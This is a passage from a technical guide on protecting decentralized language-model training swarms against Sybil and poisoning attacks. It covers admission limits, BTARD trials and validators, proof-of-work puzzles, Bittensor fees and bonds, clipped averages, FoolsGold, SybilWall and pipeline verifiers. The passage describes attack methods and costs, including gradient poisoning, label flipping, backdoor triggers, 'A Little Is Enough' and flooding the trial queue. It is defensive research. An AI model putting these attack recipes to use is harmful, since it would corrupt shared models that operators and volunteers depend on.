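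These figures don't apply to an attack, because an attacker can flood all three servers at once. Like bootstrap nodes, replicas should have different hosting companies and administrators. They also need separate network connections to help against floods. For a small project, two providers and a practised procedure for moving between them may be more useful than a third server.

**Cached peer lists** let the swarm keep running when the store is down. At the departure rate in Pluralis-8B, a list of contributors would have been about 1% out of date after an hour and 7% after six. Workers already skip addresses that don't respond, so they could still use a list that old. But a worker that deletes entries as soon as they miss a renewal would have an empty list within minutes of an outage starting. Workers should instead keep expired entries and use them only when they can't reach the store.

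The operator can also sign the whole list every few minutes and put it on ordinary web hosting with many mirrors. Agora's public dashboard already uses such a content-delivery network, so a large audience doesn't add load to the training services. Peers can safely copy a signed list from anywhere because nobody can alter it unnoticed. Each copy needs a time stamp, or an attacker could give a newcomer a list from last week. Publishing the addresses makes individual peers easier to flood. If that is a concern, the operator can encrypt the list for holders of a credential.

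**Rate limits** stop a few clients from monopolising the service. Demand in Pluralis-8B was small compared with a flooding attack, with about 147,000 requests on the busiest day, or fewer than two a second. A limit of one request a minute per account would not have bothered honest contributors, especially if each refusal included a time to try again. Limits per IP address need to be higher, because many contributors at a university or hosting company may share one address.

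The order of the checks matters as much as the limit. About 10.5% of the refusals in Pluralis-8B were for malformed requests, which a server can reject with very little work. The server should check for these first, then whether the run is full, then the account. It should test the connection last, and only for someone who is about to receive a place, because running the bandwidth test first would let every fake request use up the operator's bandwidth. The server can also store the result of each account check for a day, so that known contributors can still rejoin when Hugging Face is unavailable.

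Rate limits don't help once junk traffic has filled the server's network connection, so the admission page, like the reducers, should be behind a DDoS filtering service. The Metadata Store should have a separate address and connection, and accept only peers with a valid credential. Then a flood against the admission page keeps new peers out, but admitted peers can continue training. An attacker with one admitted peer will also learn the store's address, so the operator needs a spare address that it can send to the remaining peers in a signed message.

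After an outage, honest peers can flood the service by all reconnecting at once. Each client should wait a random time of up to a few minutes before it retries, and double that time after each failure. Peers that still have a valid credential and fairly recent weights should skip the admission queue, because the limit on joins that protects a healthy swarm would otherwise delay its recovery.

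## Making each identity cost computation or money

A limit of two or five peers per account does little to stop someone who can open accounts for free. A swarm can instead require every peer to keep supplying a scarce resource, such as computation or money. An attacker with a hundred identities but resources for ten can then keep only ten active, so their influence depends on their resources rather than on how many identities they create.

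The payment for an identity has to continue for as long as the identity exists. Suppose an attacker can spend $100 a day for 40 days. If each identity costs a single payment of $10, the attacker will have 400 by the end, but if each costs $10 a day, the attacker can never hold more than ten at once.

Honest peers have to meet the same requirement as attackers to create an identity, so it should use a resource that honest peers already have. Peers in a training swarm have graphics cards, so training work is the natural choice.

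### A trial period for newcomers

Gorbunov and colleagues charge newcomers this way in BTARD, the averaging protocol in which randomly chosen validators recompute other peers' gradients. The basic protocol starts with a fixed list of peers that can only get shorter. A separate rule lets newcomers join partway through:

1. The newcomer declares its public key and starts with an empty record in the distributed hash table.
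2. At each step, it computes a gradient on a publicly known batch, writes a hash of the gradient to its record and signs the entry.
3. The other peers leave this gradient out of the average. The newcomer can't act as a reducer or a validator.
4. Validators recompute some of its gradients. A match counts as an approval, and after a mismatch the swarm bans the newcomer.
5. After T approvals without a gap in its record, the newcomer becomes trusted, and its gradients count from then on.

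Trusted peers must also keep up their records, and one missing or invalid entry leads to a ban. A peer that spends a step as a validator has no time to compute its own gradient, so it records the hash it recomputed instead. The number of newcomers on trial can be at most half the number of trusted peers. Other applicants wait in a queue until a newcomer passes or fails.

Because of the unbroken record, an attacker gains nothing by sharing one graphics card between two identities. Suppose the card computes each gradient for identity A with probability p and otherwise for identity B, while the idle identity submits a made-up hash. The expected number of identities that survive T checks is

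pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

With T = 20 and an even split, this is about two in a million. An attacker who uses the card for a single identity ends up with one.

The rule rests on four assumptions:

- Peers can't copy gradients from each other or reuse old ones.
- Broadcasts reach all honest peers even when Sybils try to block them.
- Peers know each other's public keys and ignore messages with invalid signatures.
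- Nobody can find data to fit a given hash.

The defense also assumes that the attacker has less than half of the swarm's computing power. The assumption about broadcasts is the least certain, because GossipSub's resistance depends on how well the operator tunes it. The records also need protection, because an attacker who hides an honest peer's entries in the hash table could make that peer look as if it had missed a step.

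Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and their proofs don't cover it. They didn't directly test any trial length, but they argue that the trial should outlast the model's recovery from an attack, so that a banned attacker can't return before the damage is repaired. In their experiments with seven hostile peers out of 16, a trial lasting 10% of the training time would have been more than three times as long as the longest recovery. With about 20% of peers hostile, 1% of the training time would have been enough.

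In a 40-day run like Pluralis-8B, those figures come to four days and 9.6 hours. If newcomers left at the same rate as Pluralis-8B's contributors, only about a third would remain after the four-day trial, compared with 89% after the 9.6-hour one. A home contributor whose router restarts would also have to begin the trial again, so a practical version should allow an occasional missed entry.

### How far the trial holds back a rich attacker

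If a swarm starts with 100 trusted, honest peers and every newcomer is hostile, the cap allows 50 newcomers in the first trial period and 75 in the second.

| Time | Honest peers | Trusted fakes | Fakes on trial | Machines the attacker needs | Hostile share of trusted peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial period | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Second trial period | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 33% |
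| After the second | 100 | 125 | – | 125 | 56% |

The attacker has to run 50 machines for one trial period and 125 for the next. With four-day trials, that is 700 machine-days of honest training work. The swarm doesn't use the 500 machine-days that the fakes spend on trial. The other 200 come from the 50 fakes that are already trusted in the second period, and their gradients contribute to the run before the attack.

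Continued checking raises the number of machines the attacker needs for the same majority from 75 to 125, which is more than all the honest peers have together. Without it, peers could stop computing once they were trusted, so the attacker could move the first 50 machines to new identities.

An attacker with 101 machines can still get a bare majority after two trial periods, compared with one without the cap. The cap gives defenders one more trial period to notice a wave of newcomers, but it can't stop anyone who can outspend the honest peers.

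The attacker can also use slightly fewer machines than this, because a hostile validator can approve its target without recomputing anything. If one peer in 16 validates at each step, as in one of Gorbunov and colleagues' experiments, each trusted fake has to compute in only 15 of every 16 steps. An attacker could then support 101 trusted fakes with 95 machines, so the limit on hostile computing power should be a little below one half.

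A banned attacker can always return under a new name by completing another trial. Repeated attacks therefore take a lot of work, but the swarm must still be able to withstand them.

### Filling the queue

The example pessimistically assumes that every newcomer is hostile. If half were honest, fakes would make up about 28% of the trusted peers after two trial periods. An attacker therefore gains by keeping honest newcomers out, and can do this without a graphics card.

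An attacker spends no computation or money on an identity while it waits in the queue for its trial. Suppose validators check each peer once every ten steps on average. A fake that submits made-up hashes then lasts about ten steps before the swarm bans it, and the next fake in the queue takes its place. Keeping all 50 trial places full for 10,000 steps would take about 50,000 identities. An ordinary processor can generate that many key pairs in less than a tenth of a second, at the speed de Moura Netto and colleagues measured.

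None of these fakes would become trusted, but honest newcomers would wait behind them while honest members kept leaving. At Pluralis-8B's departure rate, 100 honest peers would shrink to 50 in about two and a half days if no one replaced them. An attacker who already had 50 trusted fakes would then control half the swarm without adding any machines.

The queue therefore needs its own protection. An operator with an admission service can limit it to one entry per account. An operator without one can require money or computation for each entry, for example by setting a puzzle that takes an hour to solve. The operator could also reserve some trial places for volunteers who took part in earlier runs, though this favours insiders.

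### Puzzles with every update

Proof of work requires a participant to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation but that others can check quickly. In Bitcoin's version, miners try inputs until one produces a hash below a target. Miners with more computing power find one sooner, so owners of specialised chips have an enormous advantage over people with ordinary computers.

Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie (2025), in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, propose a protocol called SyDeLP that reduces this advantage. It uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to run one after another, so a thousand processors can't finish one puzzle sooner than one can, although they can solve a thousand puzzles at once.

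Each participant trains on its own data, then solves a puzzle before submitting its updated model. The puzzle's inputs include the participant's public key, its signature on the update and the hash of the latest block on a blockchain. An attacker therefore can't use one solution for two identities or solve puzzles in advance. Verifier nodes discard any update without a valid solution, then filter out suspicious updates and average the rest.

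Participants whose updates pass the filter get easier puzzles, and those whose updates fail get harder ones. For a run of R rounds, the length of the puzzle is

D × ((R − α) / (R − 1))^Φ

where D is the starting length, Φ is a score that goes up by one after each accepted update and down by one after each rejected update, and α is a security setting. The discount also benefits an attacker who submits honest updates at first and uses the saved computation to support more fakes. The formula limits the attacker to α times as many fakes as it could support at the start. In a run of 100 rounds with α = 2, a participant with 99 accepted updates has a puzzle 37% as long as at the start, and an attacker who began with 20 fakes could have 40 by the end. With α = 4, the puzzle shrinks to 5%, but the attacker could have 80.

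Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP with 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, on a small model that sorted text messages into spam and legitimate mail. The malicious nodes submitted random updates, submitted reversed updates or trained on wrong labels. Each attack had one version in which they all submitted the same update and another in which their updates differed. SyDeLP kept the model's performance close to its level without an attack in more cases than two earlier defences did. All the defences failed when malicious nodes with differing updates trained on wrong labels, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell almost to zero.

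The experiments tested the filter but not whether the puzzles keep an attacker from adding nodes, because the number of malicious nodes stayed at 33 throughout. The researchers left the blockchain part and their own worst-case attack for future work. The filter would also have penalised honest nodes. It accepted 60 updates per round from a network with 67 honest nodes, so at least seven of them had an update rejected each round.

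Weak hardware is a more basic problem. SyDeLP assumes that every honest node can finish its training and its puzzle within a fixed time. Suppose a round lasts ten minutes and the slowest volunteer needs eight for training. The puzzle can then take at most two minutes on that volunteer's machine. An attacker who submits random numbers instead of training can solve five puzzles in the same ten minutes on an equally fast processor core. A longer puzzle would shut out the slowest volunteers.

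Puzzles also measure the wrong resource for a training swarm. In this example, 20 processor cores would support 100 fakes, and one large server can have more than 20 cores. Passing BTARD's trial with 100 fakes would take as much training capacity as 100 honest peers have. A puzzle is more useful as a small requirement for joining a queue than as the main limit on influence.

### What a slot costs on Bittensor

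A network can charge a fee more easily than it can require computation. Tensor Wiki, an older guide to the Bittensor blockchain, describes registering as a miner by either solving a computational puzzle or paying a fee in TAO, the blockchain's currency. Bittensor's current documentation focuses on the fee.

Bittensor's *Registration burn* says that each registration on a subnet raises the registration price by 26%, and that the price halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. By default, the price stays between 0.0005 and 100 TAO. The network doesn't refund the fee.

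A participant who pays the fee can still lose the slot later. According to *Neuron Registration*, a guide from Taostats, a company that tracks the blockchain, each new registration on a full subnet removes the participant with the lowest earnings. Newcomers are immune from removal for a set period, which is 4,096 blocks by default, or nearly 14 hours, according to Bittensor.

Taostats' *Subnet Weights Placed By Validators For Each Miner*, a page with a 2025 copyright date, showed a price of 0.30 TAO for a slot on subnet 10, where all 256 slots were taken. The slot would have cost $88 at the 9 April 2026 evening rate of $294 per TAO, reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant-72B ran on subnet 3, where the fee may have been quite different.

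Under the default rules, registering identities quickly is expensive because each registration raises the price, which then takes about 120 blocks, or 24 minutes, to fall back. If nobody else registered, an attacker who waited for the price to fall each time could buy 100 identities in 40 hours at 0.30 TAO each, or 30 TAO (about $8,800) in total.

If the attacker bought the 100 fake identities slowly and they did no work, only about 34 could hold slots at the same time. After 14 hours the first ones would lose their immunity, and since they had earned nothing, the attacker's own later registrations would push them out. To hold all 100 at once, the attacker could buy 34 slowly and the other 66 in a burst just before the first ones lost their immunity. The burst would drive the price up to the 100-TAO limit, and the total cost would be about 4,480 TAO, or $1.3 million.

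The fee protects well against a sudden flood of idle identities but poorly against a few dozen. Thirty-four slots would cost about $3,000, or about $5 on a quiet subnet at the minimum price. For the fee to protect a subnet, the minimum has to be higher, and honest newcomers also have to pay it, even if they lose their slots a day later.

### Open admission in Covenant-72B

A slot on subnet 3 did not by itself give a peer influence over Covenant-72B, because the peer also had to produce useful updates. Gauntlet, the system that scored these updates, first ran on a smaller model with 1.2 billion parameters (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*). Anyone could register without approval.

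A validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls. To catch people who submit the same work under two identities, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own data for the round. An update should lower the loss more on the data the peer trained on than on other data. If a peer's updates don't do this over many rounds, its score falls towards zero. This test shows that a peer used its assigned data, but an update trained on the data of two identities might pass for both, so a validator should also look for updates that are nearly the same.

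Gauntlet pays each peer in proportion to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. If scores grew in proportion to hardware, one peer with ten graphics cards would get 10² = 100 shares of the reward, while ten peers with one card each would get ten shares between them. People who want money therefore have a good reason to run one strong peer rather than several weaker ones.

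Reward rules that discourage Sybils may not deter someone who wants to damage the model, because that attacker wants influence over the average rather than rewards. In the smaller run, the 15 highest-scoring peers each had the same weight in the average, and everyone else had none. Once a peer was in the top 15, extra hardware gave it no more influence, but a second peer in the top 15 would have doubled its owner's share of the average.

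In Covenant-72B, hardware was a much bigger barrier than the fee. Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight B200 cards, so an attacker would have needed 88 cards to fill 11 of the 20 places in a round. On average, though, 24.4 peers submitted updates, the validator accepted 16.9, and about three places stayed empty, so an attacker with a few good peers could often have had their updates included without outscoring anyone.

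Instead of connecting directly, peers exchanged updates through cloud storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. Each peer wrote its updates to its own storage space and published the details that others needed to read them. Peers also downloaded the training text from cloud storage ahead of time. With this design, an attacker couldn't isolate a peer by surrounding it with fake neighbours, and home routers didn't need open ports. But an outage at the storage provider would have stopped everyone.

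Covenant-72B also depended on Bittensor itself. On 9 April 2026, a month after the report on the training run came out, the model's developer, Covenant AI, left the network. The Block reported that the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and suspending rewards to Covenant's subnets. Steeves denied that he could suspend them (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, so any fee fixed in TAO became about 15% cheaper in dollars for an attacker. An operator who relies on a token for security should regularly check the dollar price of an identity.

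### Bonds and stake

A fee has no effect on what a peer does after paying it. Some Bittensor subnets can therefore turn part of the fee into a bond, which Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes. The subnet locks a share of the payment and releases it as the miner earns rewards:

released = min(amount locked, k × rewards earned)

The subnet's owner sets k. Fake identities that do no work never get the bond back. If validators decide a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it, its rewards end, and the rest of its bond stays frozen. Taostats' *Miner collateral* reports that the feature is live but off by default, and that a subnet can lock as much as 95% of the fee.

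A bond costs the owner of an idle fake identity no more than a plain fee of the same size, because the owner loses the whole payment either way. But a subnet can set a bond higher than a fee without driving away honest miners, because they earn most of the bond back.

A bond also deters cheating only until the miner has earned it back. Bittensor's example has a 10-TAO price, of which 9 TAO is a bond, and k = 0.2. A cheater caught early loses money, but the whole bond is unlocked after the miner earns 45 TAO in rewards, ignoring changes in the price of the subnet's own token. The same page describes a cheater who collects 80 TAO before getting caught. That cheater would profit by 79 TAO with the bond and only 70 with a plain fee, so in this case the bond makes cheating more profitable. A training swarm has the same problem with an attacker who works honestly for weeks before sabotaging the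 model. The bond would have to stay locked until the end of the run to prevent this.

Proof-of-stake blockchains have a stronger version of the bond. An Ethereum validator has to deposit at least 32 ETH, the network's currency. Voting power depends on the amount deposited, so 3,200 ETH has the same weight under one name as under a hundred. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, the network destroys part of its deposit.

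Ethereum can take a validator's deposit automatically because two conflicting signatures prove the offence. A training swarm rarely has such clear evidence. A harmful update may come from a faulty graphics card or unusual data rather than an attack, so somebody has to judge it. BTARD comes closest to Ethereum's standard of proof, since any peer can recompute a disputed gradient. In Bittensor, the validators make that judgement without a fixed rule for when a miner loses its bond.

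Validators also put up stake. Several of them jointly determine the rewards, but in the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the most stake alone supplied the list of top peers and the location of the saved model. The security of the whole run therefore depended on that validator, and an attacker who staked more than it did could have chosen every contributor without registering any fake miners. Lidin and colleagues suggest decentralising these tasks later.

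### Choosing what to charge

For a volunteer swarm, the trial is the best main defence because it requires computation, the resource that matters, and no money. The queue should have a limit or a small puzzle, and the trial should last closer to ten hours than to four days unless the operator expects a very strong attacker. Fees and stake make more sense in runs that already pay their participants.

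The table uses the examples above. The trial figures are based on 100 honest peers, a 40-day run and a four-day trial, and the puzzle figures on two-minute puzzles in ten-minute rounds. The fee figures start from 0.30 TAO per slot, converted at $294 per TAO.

| Charge | Cost of 100 fake identities | Burden on an honest peer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial computation (BTARD) | 600 machine-days over two trials, then 100 machines for as long as the fakes stay | Four days of work that the swarm doesn't use | The attacker has more machines than the honest peers, or blocks the queue for free |
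| Puzzles (SyDeLP) | 20 processor cores, before any discounts | Up to two minutes of every ten | Attackers who skip training have time for more puzzles, and slow volunteers drop out |
| Registration fee (Bittensor) | 30 TAO ($8,800) over 40 hours if the fakes earn enough to stay, or about 4,480 TAO ($1.3 million) to hold 100 idle ones at once | 0.30 TAO ($88), again after each lost slot | A patient attacker buys a few dozen slots, then misbehaves after paying |
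| Stake (Ethereum) | 3,200 ETH, which the attacker can withdraw if the network proves no offence | 32 ETH locked up | The network can't prove the harm, or the largest stakeholder is hostile |

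## Limiting the damage from hostile peers that get in

Trials, fees and stakes limit how many identities an attacker can add to the swarm, but an attacker who meets these requirements still gets in. The harm the attacker can do depends on how the swarm combines the numbers its peers send, and on whether anyone checks them.

### How one peer can ruin a plain average

Suppose 16 peers average their gradients, and 15 of them send 1 for a particular entry. An attacker who wants the average to be −1,000 solves

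(15 × 1 + x) / 16 = −1,000

and sends x = −16,015. Any other target works the same way. Adding honest peers hardly helps, since in a swarm of 330 the attacker would just send −330,329 instead.

A robust average replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far extreme values can pull the result. The median is the best-known example. These rules rely on most gradients roughly agreeing, so they work only while the hostile share stays below some limit, at most one half. If nine of 16 peers are hostile and all send −1,000, the median is −1,000 too. A Sybil attack lets one person raise the hostile share, so a robust average works only if admission control keeps that share below the limit.

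A robust average isn't fully safe even when most peers are honest. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the hostile peers agree on a small error that stays within the normal spread of honest gradients and repeat it at every step. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that a rule can't fully remove such errors if it ignores which peer sent which gradient. A swarm therefore also has to identify and remove the peers that cheat.

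### BTARD step by step

BTARD uses a clipped average to limit the harm in any one step and random checks to limit how many harmful steps an attacker can take. It requires a training set that every peer can read. A public random seed determines which examples each peer processes, so any peer can repeat another's work.

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Every peer computes its gradient, cuts it into slices and broadcasts a hash of each slice before sending the slices to the reducers.
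2. Each reducer checks the slices against the hashes and computes their clipped average. It broadcasts a hash of the result before sending the result to everyone.
3. The peers jointly draw a random number. Each picks a random string, broadcasts a hash of it, and reveals the string once all the hashes are out. The XOR of all the strings is the result, and nobody can predict it if at least one peer chose honestly.
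4. The peers use this number to check the reducers' results.
5. The number also selects a few validators and one target for each. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step.
6. A validator that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation, and all the peers recompute the disputed gradient. They ban the target if the accusation is right and the accuser if it is false.

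In BTARD, an attacker has to commit to a false gradient before it knows whether anyone will check it. If a fault leaves nothing to recompute, as when a peer withholds data, BTARD removes both the accuser and the accused.

**The clipped average** is the vector x that satisfies

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Here gᵢ is the slice from peer i, ‖gᵢ − x‖ is its distance from x, and τ is a limit the operator sets. Each slice pulls x towards itself with a strength that grows with the distance until the distance reaches τ, then stays constant. x is the point where the pulls cancel. The examples below use single numbers and τ = 3.

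| Values sent | Plain average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and one hostile 1,000 | 251.5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 and one hostile 1,000,000 | 250,001.5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 and four hostile 1,000s | 572.3 | 997.75 |

In the second row, the honest values differ from x = 3 by −2, −1 and 0, and the attacker's value differs by 997, which the rule cuts to 3. The attacker would gain nothing by sending a million instead. But if most of the values are hostile, the clipped average ends up even further from the honest values than the plain average does. A very large τ gives the plain average, and a very small one gives something close to the median.

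**The check on the reducers** uses the same equation. The peers can't repeat a reducer's calculation because they don't have each other's slices, so they use the random number to pick a random direction. Each peer then publishes how far its own difference gᵢ − x, after clipping, points in that direction. These figures must add up to zero. If the reducer in the second row had returned 5 instead of 3, the differences would have been −3, −3, −2 and 3, which add up to −5. The reducer committed to its answer before the random number was drawn, so it can't choose an error that doesn't show up in that direction. A hostile peer could publish a false figure to cover for a hostile reducer, but a validator that checks this peer would detect it, and the swarm would ban both.

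An operator who wants to use BTARD still faces two practical problems. First, comparing hashes requires results that match to the last bit, and different models of graphics card often round differently, so an honest peer could fail a check. A mixed swarm would need either software that makes the cards produce identical results or a validator with the same card as each target. Second, BTARD averages gradients at every step, starting from shared weights. In a design like Pluralis-8B's, where peers took 20 steps of their own between rounds, a validator would have to repeat all 20 from the target's own starting weights.

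### How soon an attacker meets an honest validator

Suppose seven of 16 peers are hostile and each step has two validators. A given attacker is one of the two targets with a probability of 2/16. Its validator is equally likely to be any of the other 15 peers, nine of whom are honest. Hostile validators approve everything, so the chance that an attacker meets an honest one in a given step is

(2 / 16) × (9 / 15) = 7.5%

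Gorbunov and colleagues use 9/16 for the honest share, which gives 7.0%. Either way, an identity that cheats at every step lasts about 13 or 14 steps on average. Cheating less often lets it stay longer but doesn't increase the average number of false gradients it submits.

As the swarm bans attackers, those left are more likely to be caught, because fewer peers remain and a larger share of them are honest. The last attacker among nine honest peers has a 20% chance of being checked by an honest validator at each step. If all seven attackers cheat constantly, one validator per step should find them all in an average of about 37 steps, and two validators in about half that time.

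Two validators out of 16 peers use one eighth of the swarm's computing power. In a swarm of 330 with the same hostile share, two validators would find a given attacker only about once in 290 steps. Keeping the chance of finding that attacker near 7% per step would take about 41 validators, so checking takes the same share of computing power however large the swarm is.

### What the 2022 experiments measured

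Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD in 2022 on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with seven hostile peers out of 16. The hostile peers trained honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The table shows how many validators the swarm needed in order to recover under the stronger of two clipping settings. That setting clipped almost half of the gradient slices in normal training.

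| Attack | What the hostile peers sent | Validators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Their true gradients, reversed and multiplied by 1,000 | 1 |
| Random direction | Very large vectors, all in one random direction | 1 |
| Label flipping | Gradients computed from wrong labels | 1 |
| Delayed gradient | True gradients from 1,000 steps earlier | 1 |
| Inner product manipulation | The honest peers' average, multiplied by −0.1 or −0.6 | 1 |
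| A Little Is Enough | A coordinated error within the normal spread | 2 |

The swarm usually banned all seven within 150 steps. Three other robust averages (two kinds of median and an earlier version of the clipped average) failed against most of the attacks even with a trusted server. When there was no attack, final accuracy was only 0.6% lower with the stronger clipping setting and 0.1% higher with the weaker one. The weaker setting left training more exposed to very large gradients. The stronger one was more vulnerable to "A Little Is Enough", because it gives small coordinated errors relatively more influence.

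Attacks that began at step 10,000 had much the same effect. Hostile peers that attacked only once every ten steps stayed about ten times longer but did less damage at their peak. One validator was enough in that case, and also against three hostile peers.

The researchers then trained ALBERT-large, a language model from 2019 with about 18 million parameters, on 16 cloud machines with identical graphics cards. The run had seven hostile peers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have reached the same point if training had restarted. Clipping took less than 4% of the step time, even during an attack.

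A swarm of 64 machines, with 31 attackers and four validators, banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and its loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps. This result comes from one run of each of two attacks. None of the language-model tests included "A Little Is Enough", the attack that had needed a second validator, because it was hard to run efficiently across separate machines.

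These results are good evidence that random checks and clipping work together against a large minority of hostile peers, but weaker evidence that they would do so when training a model with billions of parameters over home connections against an attacker who adapts.

### A fake majority and the load of extra identities

BTARD's guarantees no longer hold once half of the peers are hostile. The attackers can then move the clipped average to any value they choose, as the last row of the clipping table shows. Honest peers would still settle accusations correctly, because each one recomputes the disputed gradient itself. But the attackers could ruin the weights before enough checks caught them, and the honest peers would then have to restore an earlier snapshot.

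A hostile majority can also influence the random draw. The peer that reveals its string last learns the result first, and it can force a new draw, though it is banned for doing so. An attacker with many identities can accept a few bans to protect the rest.

Extra identities slow the protocol down even if they follow its rules. With n peers there are n slices, and each peer broadcasts a hash for every slice, so each peer receives about n² hashes per step. The table assumes 32 bytes per hash and a connection of 200 megabits per second.

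| Peers | Hashes per step | Data each peer receives | Time to receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 8 kilobytes | Under a millisecond |
| 330 | 108,900 | 3.5 megabytes | 0.14 seconds |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 3.2 gigabytes | 128 seconds |

The real load is several times higher, because peers also publish the figures for checking the reducers and forward each other's messages through GossipSub. For 330 peers, the load is still small compared with the gradients. If an attacker added 9,670 fake peers, the hashes alone would take each peer over two minutes per step, even if no one sent a false gradient. BTARD caps newcomers at half the number of trusted peers, so a sudden flood can raise traffic to at most 1.5² = 2.25 times its usual level.

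An operator could instead split 330 peers into 20 groups of 16, so that each peer receives only 256 hashes. But smaller groups are easier to take over. By the earlier calculation, if a fifth of the peers are hostile, one of the 20 groups would lose its honest majority about every nine rounds. A single large group is probably better until its extra traffic starts to delay training.

Most of the protocol becomes unnecessary if the operator runs the reducers, as Pluralis did. Trusted reducers can apply the clipped average directly, and nobody has to check their results or exchange n² hashes. The operator's machines can also pick peers to check at random and recompute their gradients. With two checks among 16 peers, an attacker has a 12.5% chance of being checked at each step, and no hostile validator can falsely report that its gradients are correct. This simpler version is the better choice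 for a swarm that already depends on its operator.

### Looking for updates that resemble each other

Clipping and the median fail against a fake majority because they rely on agreement as a sign of honesty. Some other defences instead use too much agreement as a sign of Sybils.

The best known of these defences is FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed for federated learning with a trusted server. Their paper, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), begins by showing that two fake participants can be enough to corrupt a model. Ten honest participants trained a classifier of handwritten digits, each holding the images of one digit. Two fakes joined with images of 1s labelled as 7s. They outnumbered the one honest participant with correctly labelled 1s, and the final model misclassified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

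Fakes that share a goal keep pushing the model in the same direction. FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over all rounds and measures the angle between every pair of totals. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose three participants have these totals:

| Participant | Total of past updates | Highest similarity to another | Starting weight | Final weight |
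|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 |

The starting weight is 1 minus the highest similarity. FoolsGold then reduces the penalty for participants like C, whose closest match is much more similar to someone else than to them. Finally, it scales the weights so that most end up near 0 or 1. A and B lose all their influence, and adding a third copy wouldn't restore it.

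FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority. In the most extreme test, it prevented the attack with 990 fake participants and ten honest ones. Multi-Krum, a robust average that discards the updates farthest from the others, failed once more than 33% of participants were fake.

FoolsGold has several known weaknesses:

- A single attacker resembles nobody, so FoolsGold performed worst against one hostile participant. Fung and colleagues had to add Multi-Krum to stop that attack.
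- Two fakes can add opposite noise to their updates, so that they look different but the noise cancels out in the average. Comparing only the parts of the model that matter most for its output stopped this in tests on digits.
- Fakes that monitor their own similarity can send harmful updates only when it is low. With a very cautious setting, this took at least ten fakes for each honest participant who opposed them.
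- Honest participants can resemble an attacker by chance. In one test on network traffic data, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest participant.

The last weakness is the most worrying for a language-model swarm. Honest peers that draw random examples from one dataset all estimate the same gradient, so their updates should be similar. In tests where honest participants shared the same mix of data, FoolsGold still kept the success rate of attacks below 1%, because random sampling made the honest updates differ enough. Those tests used ten honest participants, small batches and fake participants that all tried to swap one label for another. Larger batches would make honest gradients more alike, and FoolsGold could then penalise honest peers.

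In a swarm without a server, each peer sees only its neighbours' updates, so a peer with one fake neighbour has no other fakes to compare it with. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) presents SybilWall, a version of FoolsGold for peer-to-peer networks. Each node passes on signed summaries of the models that other nodes have produced, so a node can compare a neighbour with fakes elsewhere in the network, although it averages only with its direct neighbours. Nodes mostly pass on summaries from nearby, because each extra hop makes a summary less than half as likely to be chosen.

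In tests with 99 honest nodes on four sets of small images, SybilWall was the only method compared that was consistently among the best. Attackers also did worse with more fake nodes than with fewer, which is what a Sybil defence should achieve. But SybilWall didn't fully stop backdoor attacks, in which the attacker teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden pattern appears. The success rate of these attacks rose slowly throughout training. Adding a median held the success rate down but reduced the model's accuracy.

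SybilWall doesn't stop single attackers, and it requires every node to have at least one honest neighbour. Werthenbach and Pouwelse leave eclipse attacks out of scope and assume that an attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each fake identity. An attacker who rents a graphics card for every identity can train those models, and a swarm that requires a card from every peer pushes attackers to rent that many.

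The filters in Mosqueda González and colleagues' 2025 experiments also failed once the malicious nodes varied their updates and trained on wrong labels. Similarity between updates can alert an operator to crude Sybils, but automatically excluding peers because of it is risky.

### Checking the stages of a pipeline

All these defences compare several versions of the same vector. In pipeline parallelism, workers also exchange activations and gradients between stages, and no other peer computes the same output for the same batch, so there is nothing to compare it with. Recomputing every output would halve the swarm's speed. A false activation also passes through all the later stages, so honest workers there produce strange results and may be mistaken for attackers.

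*SENTINEL* describes a method that researchers at Pluralis designed for this problem. It places trusted verifiers between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. Each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers in a stage normally produce:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · hₜ

Here hₜ is the average output at step t, and β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so recent steps count most. The verifier uses four measures of how far each new output is from the running average, including the average size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

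The verifier sets its limits from recent normal behaviour. It takes the median of past distances and the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles, and flags an output if its distance differs from the median by more than k times that gap. If the median were 1.0 and the percentiles 0.8 and 1.2, then k = 1.5 would flag any distance above 1.6 or below 0.4. The system adjusts k to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%.

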